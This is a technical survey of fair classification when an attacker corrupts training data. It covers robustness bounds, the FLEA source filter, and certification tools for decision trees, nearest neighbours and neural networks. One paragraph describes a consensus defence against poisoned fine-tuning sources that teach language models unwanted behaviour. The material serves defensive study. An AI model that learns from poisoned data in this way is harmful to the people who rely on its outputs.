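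The first condition is looser than the lender's real requirement because an attacker can make h* look less fair than it is, and a learner that enforced τ might then reject h*. With λ = 0.1, a required ratio of 0.8 becomes 0.77 at α = 0.1% and 0.54 at α = 1%. The second condition excludes classifiers whose ratio depends on a few approvals, like those in the examples with two groups of 500.

### Why enough approvals make the ratio stable

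The ratio of two groups' approval rates depends on four counts, the number of members and the number of approved members in each group. If the dataset has N records, an attacker who edits αN of them can change each count by at most αN. If every count is at least λN, each changes by at most a fraction α/λ of itself. The measured ratio is therefore at least ((λ − α)/(λ + α))² times the true ratio, and at most the true ratio divided by that factor. Celis and colleagues call a classifier with such limits stable.

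In the lender's table, the smallest count is the 90 approved minority applicants, or 9% of the data. At α = 1% the factor is 0.64, so the bound guarantees only that a true ratio of 0.75 will appear as a value between 0.48 and 1. The attacker can actually move it only between 0.70 and 0.80. The bound is loose because the proof assumes that all four counts can be wrong by the full 1% in the worst direction, which ten edits cannot achieve.

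A second version of the program makes better use of the limit on the attacker's budget. The lender supplies estimates of each group's size and of how many of its members h* approves, and the program computes the most harmful way to divide α between the groups. For the numbers in the table, the factor in the first condition rises from 0.64 to 0.93. The improved fairness guarantee applies only if the classifiers do not use group membership as an input.

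### The guarantee

With enough data, and as long as α is below λ/2, the basic program returns a classifier for which, up to an arbitrarily small allowance for sampling error:

The error rate exceeds that of h* by at most 2α, and the true ratio is at least τ − 8ατ/(λ − 2α).

The error bound includes 2α because false records can make h* look worse by α and another classifier look better by α. Both effects occur only if the classifiers use group membership. If they ignore it, editing the group field changes neither their decisions nor the recorded outcomes, so their measured errors stay correct and the 2α term disappears.

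For fairness, the proof multiplies the loosened threshold by a stability factor. A group whose approved members make up λ − α of the falsified data must have a true share of at least λ − 2α, which is enough to make the classifier stable. After simplification, the product is τ · ((λ − 3α)/(λ + α))². The theorem replaces this with a simpler but weaker formula. For λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.8, the two give:

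| α | Guaranteed ratio, theorem | Guaranteed ratio, sharper bound in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| 0.1% | 0.735 | 0.738 |
| 0.5% | 0.444 | 0.524 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.324 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.089 |

At α = 0.1% the shortfall is about 0.065, which a lender might accept. The theorem guarantees a ratio above zero only if λ is more than ten times α. With two groups λ can't exceed one half, so the theorem guarantees nothing when α is 5% or more. Konstantinov and Lampert's guarantee for a 20% minority becomes vacuous at α = 0.95%, almost the same value as for the guarantee in the table.

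Unlike their guarantee, this theorem bounds the classifier's own fairness. It also limits the gap between the groups' approval rates. For example, if the true ratio of those rates is at least 0.735 and the higher rate is 60%, the gap is at most 16 percentage points.

The fairness bound holds for any classifier that meets the two conditions, but the accuracy bound also requires the lender's assumption about h* to be correct. A lender that sets λ too high may exclude h* and end up with a much less accurate classifier, or none. Setting λ too low weakens the fairness bound.

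The same guarantee holds under nasty noise, where the attacker can rewrite every field of the chosen records. The proof requires only that the attacker cannot change the share of any kind of record by more than α, which is true of both attackers. Knowing that only group membership can be falsified therefore does not improve the lender's fairness guarantee. It helps only with accuracy, and only for classifiers that ignore group membership.

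### What no learner can achieve

Celis and colleagues also prove three impossibility theorems for the ratio of approval rates. Like the example of the two towns, the proofs use populations that the attacker can make indistinguishable. That example needed a specially built hypothesis class, but the theorems apply to every class that can label a few combinations of input and group in all possible ways, including common decision trees and some support vector machines. The new constructions also defeat classifiers that use group membership, which the attack on the two towns could not defeat.

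The first theorem shows that without λ, for every α above zero and every τ between 0.5 and 1, no learner can guarantee both a ratio above 0.5 and an excess error below 50 points. The proof uses a minority smaller than α. About half the majority visits branch 1 and would repay, and the rest visits branch 2 and would default. The minority splits about equally between two of branches 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker hides which two.

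An accurate classifier approves about half the majority. If it approves minority applicants at two or more branches, then in some town it approves every minority applicant, and the ratio is about one half. If it approves them at one branch or none, then in some town it approves no minority applicants, and the ratio is zero.

The result holds for every α above zero, but it is less alarming for most lenders than it sounds, because the minority in the proof shrinks along with α. The theorem also covers only deterministic classifiers. A lender could instead approve each minority applicant at random, with probability equal to the majority's approval rate. Its ratio would then be close to 1 in all three towns, and it would make few extra mistakes because the minority is so small.

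The second theorem assumes that λ is known and shows that a learner cannot avoid a shortfall of order α/λ unless its error is large. With λ = 0.1, α = 0.1% and τ = 1, the proof implies that no learner with an excess error below 39 points can guarantee a ratio above about 0.997. The program guarantees 0.92, so its shortfall is nearly 30 times the proven minimum.

According to the third theorem, no learner can guarantee an excess error below α, however little fairness the lender demands. The proof uses rare inputs at which one group repays and the other defaults. The attacker swaps the recorded group in half of those records, so the learner can't tell which group repays.

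### If the errors are random

Most research on wrong group labels assumes that the errors are random. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020), an earlier paper by Celis, Vishnoi and two others, assumes that each label flips independently with a known probability. A lender can correct for such errors.

Suppose 10% of each group in the lender's table is recorded in the other group. On average, the data then show 129 approvals among 260 minority applicants and 441 among 740 majority applicants, a ratio of 0.83. The lender knows that the 129 consist of 90% of the true minority approvals and 10% of the true majority approvals, and that approvals total 570. Solving these two equations gives 90 minority approvals and 480 majority approvals. The same method recovers the group sizes, and so the true ratio of 0.75. More data can make this estimate as precise as the lender wants,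 but it cannot undo an attacker's edits.

The correction can backfire when an attacker chooses whose records to change. In an example from Celis and colleagues, scaled here to 1,000 applicants in two equal groups, a perfect classifier approves 200 people in the first group and 250 in the second, so the ratio of approval rates is 0.8. The attacker changes the records of 50 refused members of the second group to list them in the first. A correction that is given the exact number of people moved, but assumes they were typical of their group, estimates 172 and 278 approvals and a ratio of 0.62. It therefore rejects the perfect classifier, and any classifier it accepts misjudges at least a quarter of applicants.

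A more cautious method by Wang and colleagues requires exactly equal rates on every population within a given distance of the data. Celis and colleagues give an example in which only a model that approves everyone or refuses everyone meets this requirement, even though the attacker changes nothing.

It is reasonable to assume that errors are random when someone deliberately randomizes them. In randomized response, a survey technique that protects privacy, respondents give false answers with a known probability. Celis and colleagues accept that methods designed for random errors can do better in that setting. The assumption is less likely to hold when loan officers skip questions about race.

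Recent tests still use random errors. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) flips the recorded sex in a random 20% of training records from the Adult census data. In a test on face images, *FairSplit* (2026) reduced the demographic parity gap from 53 to 28 points when 10% of group labels were wrong at random, but the improvement disappeared when 30% were wrong. Neither result shows how well the methods would work if an attacker chose the errors.

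### Experiments with chosen errors

Celis and colleagues tested their second program on linear classifiers that do not use group membership. Their attacker first works out the best fair classifier. It then takes people in one group whom that classifier refuses, starting with the clearest refusals, and records them as members of the other group. This raises the first group's apparent approval rate. One version relabels people who were correctly refused, and another relabels people who were refused by mistake. Neither is meant to be the worst possible attack.

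The first test used 1,000 artificial records, two equal groups and a required ratio of 0.8. The attacker moved correctly refused people:

| Learner | α = 0 | α = 3% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 100% accurate, ratio 0.80 | 100%, 0.80 | 100%, 0.80 |
| Correction for random errors | 100%, 0.80 | 86%, 0.79 | 80%, 0.80 |
| Error-tolerant program | 99%, 0.80 | 100%, 0.80 | 100%, 0.80 |

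The attack made the random-error method much less accurate. But the unconstrained learner did as well as the error-tolerant program, because the most accurate classifier was already fair enough and the attacker could not influence a learner that doesn't use group membership. The test shows that correcting for the wrong kind of error is harmful, but it doesn't show that the error-tolerant program makes decisions fairer.

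COMPAS is a harder test. The researchers used 6,172 records with gender as the protected attribute, a required ratio of 0.9 and an α of 3.5%:

| Learner | Attack using correct refusals | Attack using mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 67% accurate, ratio 0.80 | 67%, 0.80 |
| Error-tolerant program | 60%, 0.92 | 61%, 0.91 |
| Equalized odds adjustment by Hardt and colleagues | 65%, 0.87 | 58%, 0.83 |
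| A second random-error method | about 65%, at most 0.84 | 57%, 0.97 |

The error-tolerant program was the only one of these to exceed the required ratio under both attacks, but it was less accurate than the unconstrained learner. Giving everyone the positive decision is right about 55% of the time on these data. The unconstrained learner beat that by 12 points, and the program beat it by about half as much. When the researchers flipped group labels at random instead, the equalized odds adjustment had the best combination of accuracy and fairness.

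The theorem for the basic program certifies almost none of these results. At an α of 5%, it gives no guarantee for any two groups. At 3%, λ could be at most 0.4 on the artificial data, which would guarantee a ratio of 0.24, far below the measured 0.80. On COMPAS the theorem would need λ above 0.35, but women make up only about a fifth of the records. Even the sharper bound from the proof would guarantee a ratio of only about 0.13, and only if the classifier gave every woman the positive decision.

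The experiments also departed from the theory. The researchers used a general-purpose solver that may miss the best classifier or return one that breaks the conditions. They set λ by a rule of thumb that, as written, equals each group's whole share of the data, which would be correct only if h* approved everyone.

The loosened threshold allows stronger attacks at these rates. With λ = 0.2 and α = 3.2%, the basic program accepts a measured ratio of 0.42 even though the lender asked for 0.8. This helps explain why the attack by Jo and colleagues, which altered 3.2% of the records, succeeded against the method.

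## Does it help if the data come from several separate sources?

Separate sources help if the lender knows which source each record came from and the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources. With enough records per source, the lender can then measure any classifier's error rate and demographic parity gap as precisely as it likes, even if the attacker has rewritten 40% of the data. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues proved this for accuracy in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020), and Iofinova and colleagues extended it to fairness.

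### Why the source of a record matters

In the two-towns proof, the attacker controlled about 100 of 2,000 records and made the towns indistinguishable. Suppose the 2,000 records come from 20 suppliers with 100 records each, and the attacker controls one supplier, so α is still 5%. To produce the same combined dataset, that supplier would have to deliver 100 applicants who all visited branches 3 and 4. The honest suppliers have about five such applicants each, so the false data are easy to spot.

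The attacker could instead deliver data that look exactly like honest data from the other town. Then the data from 19 suppliers fit one town and the data from one supplier fit the other, so the lender can go with the majority. This fails when the attacker controls ten of the 20 suppliers, because half of the data then fit Town A and half fit Town B, whichever town is real.

A lender that merges the records before training faces the single-dataset limit again, because it can no longer compare suppliers. Konstantinov and colleagues proved this for accuracy, for every hypothesis class with two classifiers that agree on one input and disagree on another. For any learner that merges its sources, there is a population on which some classifier in the class is perfect, but the learner's error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability above 5%. At α = 40%, this bound is 8.3%, and more data doesn't reduce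 it. The attacker in this proof can alter only its own sources, so besides confining the attacker, the learner has to use the information about which source each record came from.

The sources must also be large, because knowing which source a record came from doesn't help if each source contains only one record. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) quantified this for a simpler task, estimating how common each of several categories is. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) reports that the 2017 paper showed the errors in the estimated shares can add up to at least α/√(2n), where n is the number of records per source. At α = 10%, this is one percentage point with 50 records per source and a tenth of a point with 5,000. Adding more sources of the same size does not lower this bound.

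### How FLEA filters sources

FLEA, the method of Iofinova and colleagues, compares every pair of sources and discards those that look too different from the rest. It then merges the remaining sources and gives them to any ordinary fair learner. It uses three distances:

| Distance | What it measures between two sources |
|---|---|
| Discrepancy | The largest difference in error rate for any one classifier in the hypothesis class |
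| Disparity | The largest difference in demographic parity gap for any one classifier, counting the gap's direction |
| Disbalance | The difference in the minority's share of the records |

Suppose one source matches the lender's original table of 1,000 applicants and another is a copy that an attacker has altered. If the attacker flips every outcome, the classifier in the table appears to misjudge 89% of applicants instead of 11%, so the discrepancy is at least 78 points. The disparity is zero because approval rates don't depend on who repaid. If the attacker instead swaps everyone's recorded group, the 15-point approval gap favors the minority rather than the majority, so the disparity is at least 30 points. The discrepancy is then zero if the classifiers ignore group membership.

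Disbalance matters because FLEA merges the sources it keeps. Suppose a classifier approves 60% of 800 majority applicants and 45% of 200 minority applicants in one source. In another source, it approves 95% of 200 majority applicants and 80% of 800 minority applicants. The majority's approval rate is 15 points higher than the minority's in each source, but 6 points lower in the merged data (67% versus 73%).

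FLEA adds the three distances to get one score for each pair of sources. The scores below are invented. Sources 1 to 3 are clean, source 4 contains harmless changes made by the attacker, and source 5 contains harmful changes.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Third-lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Source 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
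| Source 3 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Source 4 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Source 5 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

With five sources, FLEA takes the third-lowest score in each row, including the zero for the source itself. It then keeps the sources whose result is at most 0.09, the third-lowest value in the last column. In general it uses a quantile just above one half, so it doesn't need the number of clean sources as an input.

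Here FLEA keeps sources 1, 2 and 4. It drops a clean source and keeps an altered one, source 4, but this does little damage. Source 4's low scores mean that every classifier has about the same error rate and gap on it as on the clean sources.

An attacker who controls sources 4 and 5 might make them identical, so that the score between them is zero. The third-lowest score in each of their rows would still come from a comparison with a clean source, so it would be about 0.6, and FLEA would drop both. If three of the five sources were bad and identical, FLEA would keep them and drop the clean ones.

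### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose more than half of the sources are untouched random samples from the true distribution, and the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension. Iofinova and colleagues prove that if each source has enough records, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier in the class and against any attacker:

The error rate and the demographic parity gap on the filtered data each differ from their true values by at most order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

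The corruption rate does not appear in this bound. Both differences shrink to zero as the sources grow, whereas with a single dataset the attacker's influence never disappears. A lender can therefore use the filtered data both to train a classifier and to measure its true fairness gap.

In the proof, large clean sources all resemble the true distribution and therefore each other, so the filter's cutoff is low. Any source that passes must resemble more than half of all sources. More than half are clean, so it resembles at least one clean source and therefore the true distribution. The theorem assumes that the attacker's sources are fixed in advance, but the same argument works if the attacker inspects all the data before choosing which sources to alter, because the proof allows for unrepresentative samples in every source.

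The proof's constants are very large. With five sources, a 20% minority, a VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, each source needs about 15 billion records before the formula bounds the error in the measured gap below 100 points, and nearly three trillion to bring that bound down to 5 points. The theorem shows that the attacker can't keep the error above a fixed level as the sources grow, but it requires too much data to certify a real lender's model.

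Clean sources may also differ from one another, as hospitals in different regions do. Let η (eta) be the largest total variation distance between any clean source and the true distribution, both overall and within each group. The theorem then adds a term proportional to η, which more data cannot remove. Some such term seems unavoidable. If applicants repay when their credit score is at least 50 out of 100, but the cutoff in the lender's data is 51, even a perfect learner will misjudge applicants who score at least 50 but below 51.

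This term also grows as the minority shrinks. With a 20% minority and unlimited data, the formula allows the measured gap to be off by 13 points at η = 0.1% and by 99 points at η = 0.5%. The theorem doesn't apply unless η is below P0/18, which is 1.1% here. Honest variation between sources therefore weakens this guarantee at about the same rates as manipulation weakens the single-dataset guarantee.

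False records cause the same problem when they are scattered across every source, as when a credit repair firm disputes entries at all the credit bureaus or loan officers skip questions at all of a bank's branches. One can treat the false records as a difference between each source and the true distribution. But if 0.1% of the records in every source are false and all of them concern a minority that makes up 20% of the records, then 0.5% of that group's records are false, which is enough to make the bound nearly useless.

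### How well the filter works in experiments

Iofinova and colleagues split each of four datasets into five equal sources and altered two of them, so α was 40%. They tried ten manipulations, such as flipping outcomes or groups, overwriting one with the other, and the anchoring attacks of Mehrabi and colleagues, plus a control with no changes. The protected attribute was gender, and the learner was logistic regression with a penalty for unfairness. Each cell shows the lowest accuracy and the largest demographic parity gap across all eleven cases:

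| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Drugs | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge everything | 66.2%, 22.4 points | 63.1%, 21.1 | 60.0%, 27.7 | 58.0%, 21.3 |
| One classifier per source, majority vote | 69.9%, 9.1 | 64.9%, 12.9 | 61.0%, 33.2 | 61.9%, 37.7 |
| Wang and colleagues' cautious method | 52.8%, 84.6 | 53.7%, 42.9 | 55.2%, 51.5 | 34.4%, 18.9 |
| Hierarchical reweighting of losses | 66.8%, 49.3 | 52.9%, 70.7 | 54.6%, 59.3 | 41.2%, 74.8 |
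| 2020 discrepancy filter | 69.3%, 22.4 | 63.1%, 21.1 | 60.0%, 27.7 | 58.0%, 21.3 |
| FLEA | 70.2%, 2.1 | 65.9%, 5.5 | 64.3%, 7.4 | 65.9%, 6.6 |
| Oracle | 70.3%, 1.8 | 66.2%, 3.8 | 64.4%, 6.4 | 67.3%, 5.6 |

The oracle has a list of the clean sources and trains only on those. FLEA came within two points of it on every measure. The method by Wang and colleagues and the reweighting method were designed for different problems, so their poor results are not surprising.

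The 2020 filter by Konstantinov and colleagues removes a source only if its discrepancy from too many others exceeds a threshold taken from their theory. With this little data, Adult was the only dataset where the threshold was well below the largest possible discrepancy, so the filter removed nothing on the others. FLEA works better because it ranks sources and does not require proof that one is bad.

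On two of the datasets, though, a classifier that gave everyone the more common label would have been more accurate than even the oracle and would have had no gap. About 76% of people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and 70% of the German borrowers are good risks. Those results show that the filter finds bad sources, but not that the resulting classifiers are worth using.

The researchers also used census data from 51 sources (the 50 US states and one more), with up to 10,000 people each, to predict who earns more than $50,000. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right about 65% of the time on this data.

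| Altered sources | Merge everything | Majority vote | FLEA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.7%, 13.0 points | 74.3%, 6.2 | 75.4%, 0.5 | 75.2%, 0.4 |
| 20 | 71.2%, 26.6 | 71.9%, 18.3 | 75.3%, 0.6 | 75.3%, 0.3 |
| 25 | 58.2%, 26.1 | 65.8%, 39.6 | 74.0%, 5.8 | 75.1%, 0.4 |

FLEA matched the oracle until almost half of the sources were altered. The theorem almost certainly doesn't cover this result, because it would require the data from every unaltered state to differ from the true distribution by less than 2.7%, and US states differ by more than that in racial makeup alone.

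The researchers removed one distance at a time and found that discrepancy mattered most. Without it, FLEA's worst accuracy on Adult fell from 70.3% to 63.7%. Removing disparity raised the worst gap in the census data from 0.5 to 4.4 points when 20 sources were altered. Removing disbalance made no clear difference, so the problem it guards against may be rare in practice.

FLEA did less well with boosted decision trees, a more flexible kind of classifier. The researchers still filtered with linear classifiers to save time, which the theorem does not cover. The worst gap on COMPAS was 12.2 points, compared with 7.0 for the oracle.

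None of these attacks was designed to fool FLEA. The results are good evidence that it protects against careless data handling and known attacks, but weaker evidence that it protects against an attacker who knows how the filter works.

### When half or more of the sources are bad

If the attacker controls at least half of the sources, the lender needs either a weaker goal or more information. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies both. The learner can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is good, or use a few verified records to choose one answer from the list. A short list can be enough because, if 40% of the sources are clean, the data can contain at most two separate groups of that size.

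Later work has developed both ideas. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) returns a list when most sources may be bad. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) learns simple threshold rules from mostly adversarial crowd workers, using some trusted data. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced inaccurate lists, so choosing from them with verified records could only give an inaccurate answer, and it studies when greater accuracy is possible. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019), an earlier paper by Konstantinov and Lampert, gives more weight to sources that resemble a trusted dataset. These papers are about accuracy or estimation, and none gives a guarantee for group fairness.

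*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that more sources teach the wanted behavior than teach any single unwanted one, rather than that most sources are honest. Four of seven sources could then be bad, provided they are bad in different ways. A coordinated attacker could break this assumption. The method fine-tunes a separate language model on each source's data, then trains a new model on responses that reflect what the separate models agree on. In experiments, this suppressed unwanted behavior such as unsafe medical advice, but the researchers did not test group fairness.

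Banks may be unable to pool customer records. *Fairis* is designed for organizations that share only model updates, and it gives less weight to those whose models have larger equal opportunity gaps. In a group of three with gaps of 85, 22 and 22 points, its stricter setting gives the first organization 9% of the total weight instead of a third. The proof holds only if the attacker controls a minority of the organizations and every organization reports its own gap honestly. Even then, it limits the attacker's weight but not the shared model's gap. In tests, the method gave no protection when the honest organizations' models were already unfair.

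### Can a computer find the distances?

Discrepancy and disparity are each a maximum over all classifiers in the hypothesis class. Finding that maximum exactly is NP-hard for linear classifiers, meaning that no known method is fast on all large inputs. FLEA's software therefore approximates it by training a classifier. For discrepancy, it flips the outcomes in one of the two sources, merges the sources and trains a classifier to predict the outcomes in the merged data. A classifier that does this well is accurate on the unflipped source and inaccurate on the other source's original outcomes. For disparity, the software trains a classifier to predict group membership in one source and the opposite of group membership in the other.

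Each trained classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance between two sources, and the true distance may be larger. A harmful source can therefore look closer to the clean ones than it is, and an attacker could design its data to cause this. The theorem assumes exact distances, so its guarantee does not cover the software. The software also has to train two classifiers for every pair of sources. That means 2,550 classifiers for the 51 census sources, and the number would be impractical with thousands of sources.

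Researchers have found fast methods with guarantees for related problems. Jain and Orlitsky's method for estimating category shares runs in a fraction of a second and worked in simulations with up to 49% bad sources. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) extends the theory to other problems, including binary classification. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) proves that a closely related form of discrepancy is hard to compute in general, but it gives efficient tests for a narrower version, which compares one already trained classifier with a limited set of alternatives. These tests work for certain hypothesis classes and training distributions, and cover only error.

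The method in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) avoids the search over classifiers. It improves a model step by step, and at each step it filters the updates computed from the sources. It also fits a separate model for each source, so clean sources may differ. With several common methods, an attacker can cause an error of order α√(d/n) in the estimated parameters of a model with d parameters. The new method reduces this to about α/√n, which is ten times smaller for a model with 100 parameters and nearly the best possible. It still needs a clean majority and a well-behaved loss function. Its guarantee covers the model's parameters, and nobody has yet turned it into a bound on the gap between groups.

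## Can software check every dataset the attacker could have altered?

Software can often do this if the model is small and few records are false. The impossibility results described earlier concern what a learner can guarantee before anyone collects data. A lender that already has a dataset and a trained model can ask the narrower question of whether an applicant would have received the same decision if nobody had altered the data. Software can sometimes prove that the applicant would have. Most such proofs cover one decision at a time, rather than the gap between two groups.

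### Working backward from the altered data

The earlier argument about flipped labels applies to any kind of alteration. If an attacker altered at most k records, the original dataset is within k changes of the one the lender has. So if every dataset within k changes leads to the same decision, the original would have led to that decision too.

The software considers the attacker's changes in reverse. If the attacker flipped labels, the software considers flipping them back. If the attacker added records of invented people, it considers deleting records. If the attacker deleted records of real people, it considers adding records with unknown contents. Malicious noise overwrites records, so the software considers one deletion and one addition for each false record.

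The lender also has to convert a corruption rate into a number of records. With 1,000 records and α = 1%, an attacker under malicious noise controls 10 records on average, but the lender must allow for 15 to be 95% sure of covering the actual number.

Software cannot feasibly train a model on every possible dataset. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 of 1,000 labels to flip, and training a model for each would take about eight trillion years at a thousandth of a second per model. If people are missing from the data, the number of possible datasets can be infinite, because a missing person's income could be anything.

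### Replacing numbers with ranges

In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) avoid listing the datasets by running the learner once and replacing each number in its calculations with a range that covers its value under every permitted dataset.

Here is how this works for a very small tree. A lender has records of 100 past borrowers, and at most two of the recorded outcomes are wrong. The learner builds a tree that asks a single question, and it can choose between two:

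| Question | Answer | Borrowers | Recorded as repaid | True share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income? | Yes | 50 | 45 | 86–94% |
| High income? | No | 50 | 10 | 16–24% |
| Owns a home? | Yes | 50 | 35 | 66–74% |
| Owns a home? | No | 50 | 20 | 36–44% |

The learner picks the question with the lower score. Each answer adds 2·n·p·(1 − p) to its question's score, where n is the number of borrowers who gave that answer and p is the share of them who repaid. The score is low when borrowers with the same answer mostly had the same outcome. On the recorded data, the income question scores 25 and the home question scores 45.

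Replacing the shares with ranges gives the income question a score between 17.3 and 33.3, and the home question a score between 37.3 and 53.3. The learner picks the question with the lower score, and these ranges don't overlap, so it picks the income question whichever outcomes are wrong. At least 86% of high-income borrowers repaid, so the tree approves every high-income applicant. This short calculation covers all 5,051 possible datasets.

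If four outcomes may be wrong, the cost ranges become 10.3 to 42.3 and 30.3 to 62.3. They now overlap, so the software must allow for either question. For a high-income applicant who rents, the income question leads to approval and the home question to refusal, so the software gives no certificate.

In fact, the applicant's approval is safe, because no four corrections can raise the income question's score above 30.8 or lower the home question's score below 41.2. The ranges are too wide because the calculation allows all four errors to fall under both answers at once, and treats p and 1 − p as if they could vary separately. Researchers call such a method sound but incomplete, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe prediction but fails to certify some safe ones.

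### Decision trees

Meyer and her co-authors built this method into a program called Antidote-P. The user describes the suspected errors as a mix of missing records, flipped labels and fake records. Each kind can apply to everyone or only to one group, such as women with a negative label.

For each dataset, the researchers used the shallowest tree that was about as accurate as a deeper one. The trees for COMPAS and a drug-use dataset ask one question, and the tree for Adult asks up to two in a row. Their accuracy was 64%, 76% and 83% respectively. The table shows how many test predictions Antidote-P certified when a given percentage of the training data might be wrong:

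| Dataset and permitted errors | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, missing records | 81.9% | 45.3% | 9.2% |
| COMPAS, flipped labels | 71.5% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| COMPAS, flipped labels, only Black people recorded as reoffending | 81.9% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Adult, missing records | 86.9% | 60.9% | out of memory |
| Adult, flipped labels | 72.9% | 34.8% | out of memory |
| Adult, flipped labels, only women recorded as low earners | 97.0% | 71.0% | 25.8% |
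| Drug use, flipped labels | 94.5% | 92.1% | 7.1% |

An error rate of 0.1% means about five people in COMPAS and 33 in Adult. Most predictions hold at that rate, but few hold at 1%, and the attacks described earlier used about 9%. Flipped labels do more damage than missing records because a flip amounts to deleting one record and adding another with the opposite label. COMPAS has the least robust predictions because even its best question separates the two outcomes poorly, so a few errors can change the prediction.

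Larger trees are much harder to certify. With 0.1% of labels in doubt, allowing three questions in a row instead of one cuts the certified share from 71.5% to 34.0% on COMPAS and from 94.5% to 8.5% on the drug-use data. This is because the software has to allow for all the errors falling in the same branch, which holds only part of the data.

Running time also rises steeply with the share of labels in doubt. Checking a prediction on COMPAS or the drug-use data typically took less than a tenth of a second. Checking a single Adult prediction took 0.6 seconds with 0.1% of labels in doubt, but more than 13 minutes with 0.4%. With 0.6%, it took almost an hour and a half and used 60 gigabytes of memory.

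### Whose predictions are certified?

Antidote-P certifies single predictions and doesn't bound any group measure, but the share of predictions it certifies can differ greatly between groups. With 0.4% of COMPAS labels in doubt, it certified 50.4% of predictions for White women, 38.8% for White men and none for Black people. These figures show how many of the tree's predictions provably don't depend on the doubtful labels, not how the tree treated each group.

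Meyer and colleagues tested whether overly wide ranges alone caused the disparity. They retrained the tree 10,000 times, each time flipping a random 3% of the training labels, and compared the predictions for 100 test people. At least one retrained tree changed the prediction for 50% of the Black women, 37% of the Black men, 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men. These percentages are rough because each group was small, but they suggest that part of the disparity is real.

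The disparity also depends on which errors the user considers possible. The researchers assumed in one case that only the labels of White people recorded as not reoffending could be wrong, because police may have overlooked their offenses. The differences between groups then nearly disappeared, and Black men had the highest certified share. Someone who chooses the wrong assumption could be badly misled about whose predictions are reliable.

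Together, the two approaches left about four in five COMPAS predictions unresolved when 1% of labels were in doubt. Antidote-P certified 3% of the predictions, and random flipping changed the prediction for 15 of the 100 people.

### Nearest neighbors

A nearest-neighbor classifier decides each case by a majority vote among the K most similar past cases. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) certifies its decisions against flipped labels. Flips don't change which past cases are most similar, so checking the vote is easy. The winning label must lead by more than twice the number of flips, because each flip can take a vote from one side and give it to the other. If 12 of the 15 most similar borrowers repaid, the decision to approve stands after any four flips (8 votes to 7 at worst) but could change after five.

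Flips can also affect the choice of K, because the learner picks the value that best predicts held-out training cases. The software therefore calculates a range of possible error rates for each K and keeps every K that could have the lowest error rate. It certifies a decision only if every K it kept leads to that decision.

| Dataset | Records | Flips allowed | Certified | Certified, and same decision if the person's sex were different | Time per person, flips only |
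|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 52 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.2 s |
| Student | 649 | 1 | 60.0% | 44.6% | 0.2 s |
| German credit | 1,000 | 10 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 0.2 s |
| COMPAS | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0% | 65.3% | 0.3 s |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 50 | 83.2% | 73.3% | 2.3 s |
| Adult | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2% | 52.5% | 2.2 s |

On the two smallest datasets, the researchers could also try every possible flip. They found that 50.0% of predictions were stable for Salary and 70.8% for Student, so the software had missed a third of the stable predictions for Salary and about 15% for Student. The true share is unknown for the larger datasets.

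The method is much faster than Antidote-P on large datasets, but it covers only flipped labels. It also favors classifiers that average over many people, because a label must win by more than 100 votes to withstand 50 flips, which requires K above 100.

The certificates that also cover a change of sex certify individual fairness, which here means that two people who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision. They still do not limit the gap between groups. A classifier that never uses sex as an input meets the individual condition for everyone, but it can approve far more men than women if it relies on other features that differ between them.

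Li and colleagues also certified predictions while allowing small changes to the person's other details. In both COMPAS and Adult, the smallest of four race-and-sex groups had the highest certified share. They suggest this is because people in a rare group have few close neighbors, so small changes in their details have less effect on which past cases count as nearest. A high certified share for a minority may therefore have little to do with how well the data represent it.

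### Looking for a counterexample in neural networks

Neural networks are harder to analyze because training them takes many small steps, each of which depends on the one before. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) look for evidence that a prediction is unstable instead of trying to prove it stable. Their program searches for a counterfactual dataset, a version of the training data in which a few flipped labels would have changed the prediction for a particular person.

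To decide which labels to flip, the program ranks the training records in two ways and averages the results. The first ranking uses a linear regression, in which the prediction for a person is a weighted sum of the training labels, so labels with larger weights affect it more. The second is based on which training records activate the same neurons in the network as the person's record. The program flips the top-ranked label, retrains the network and checks the prediction. If the prediction hasn't changed, it tries other flips, up to 0.1% of the labels on larger datasets.

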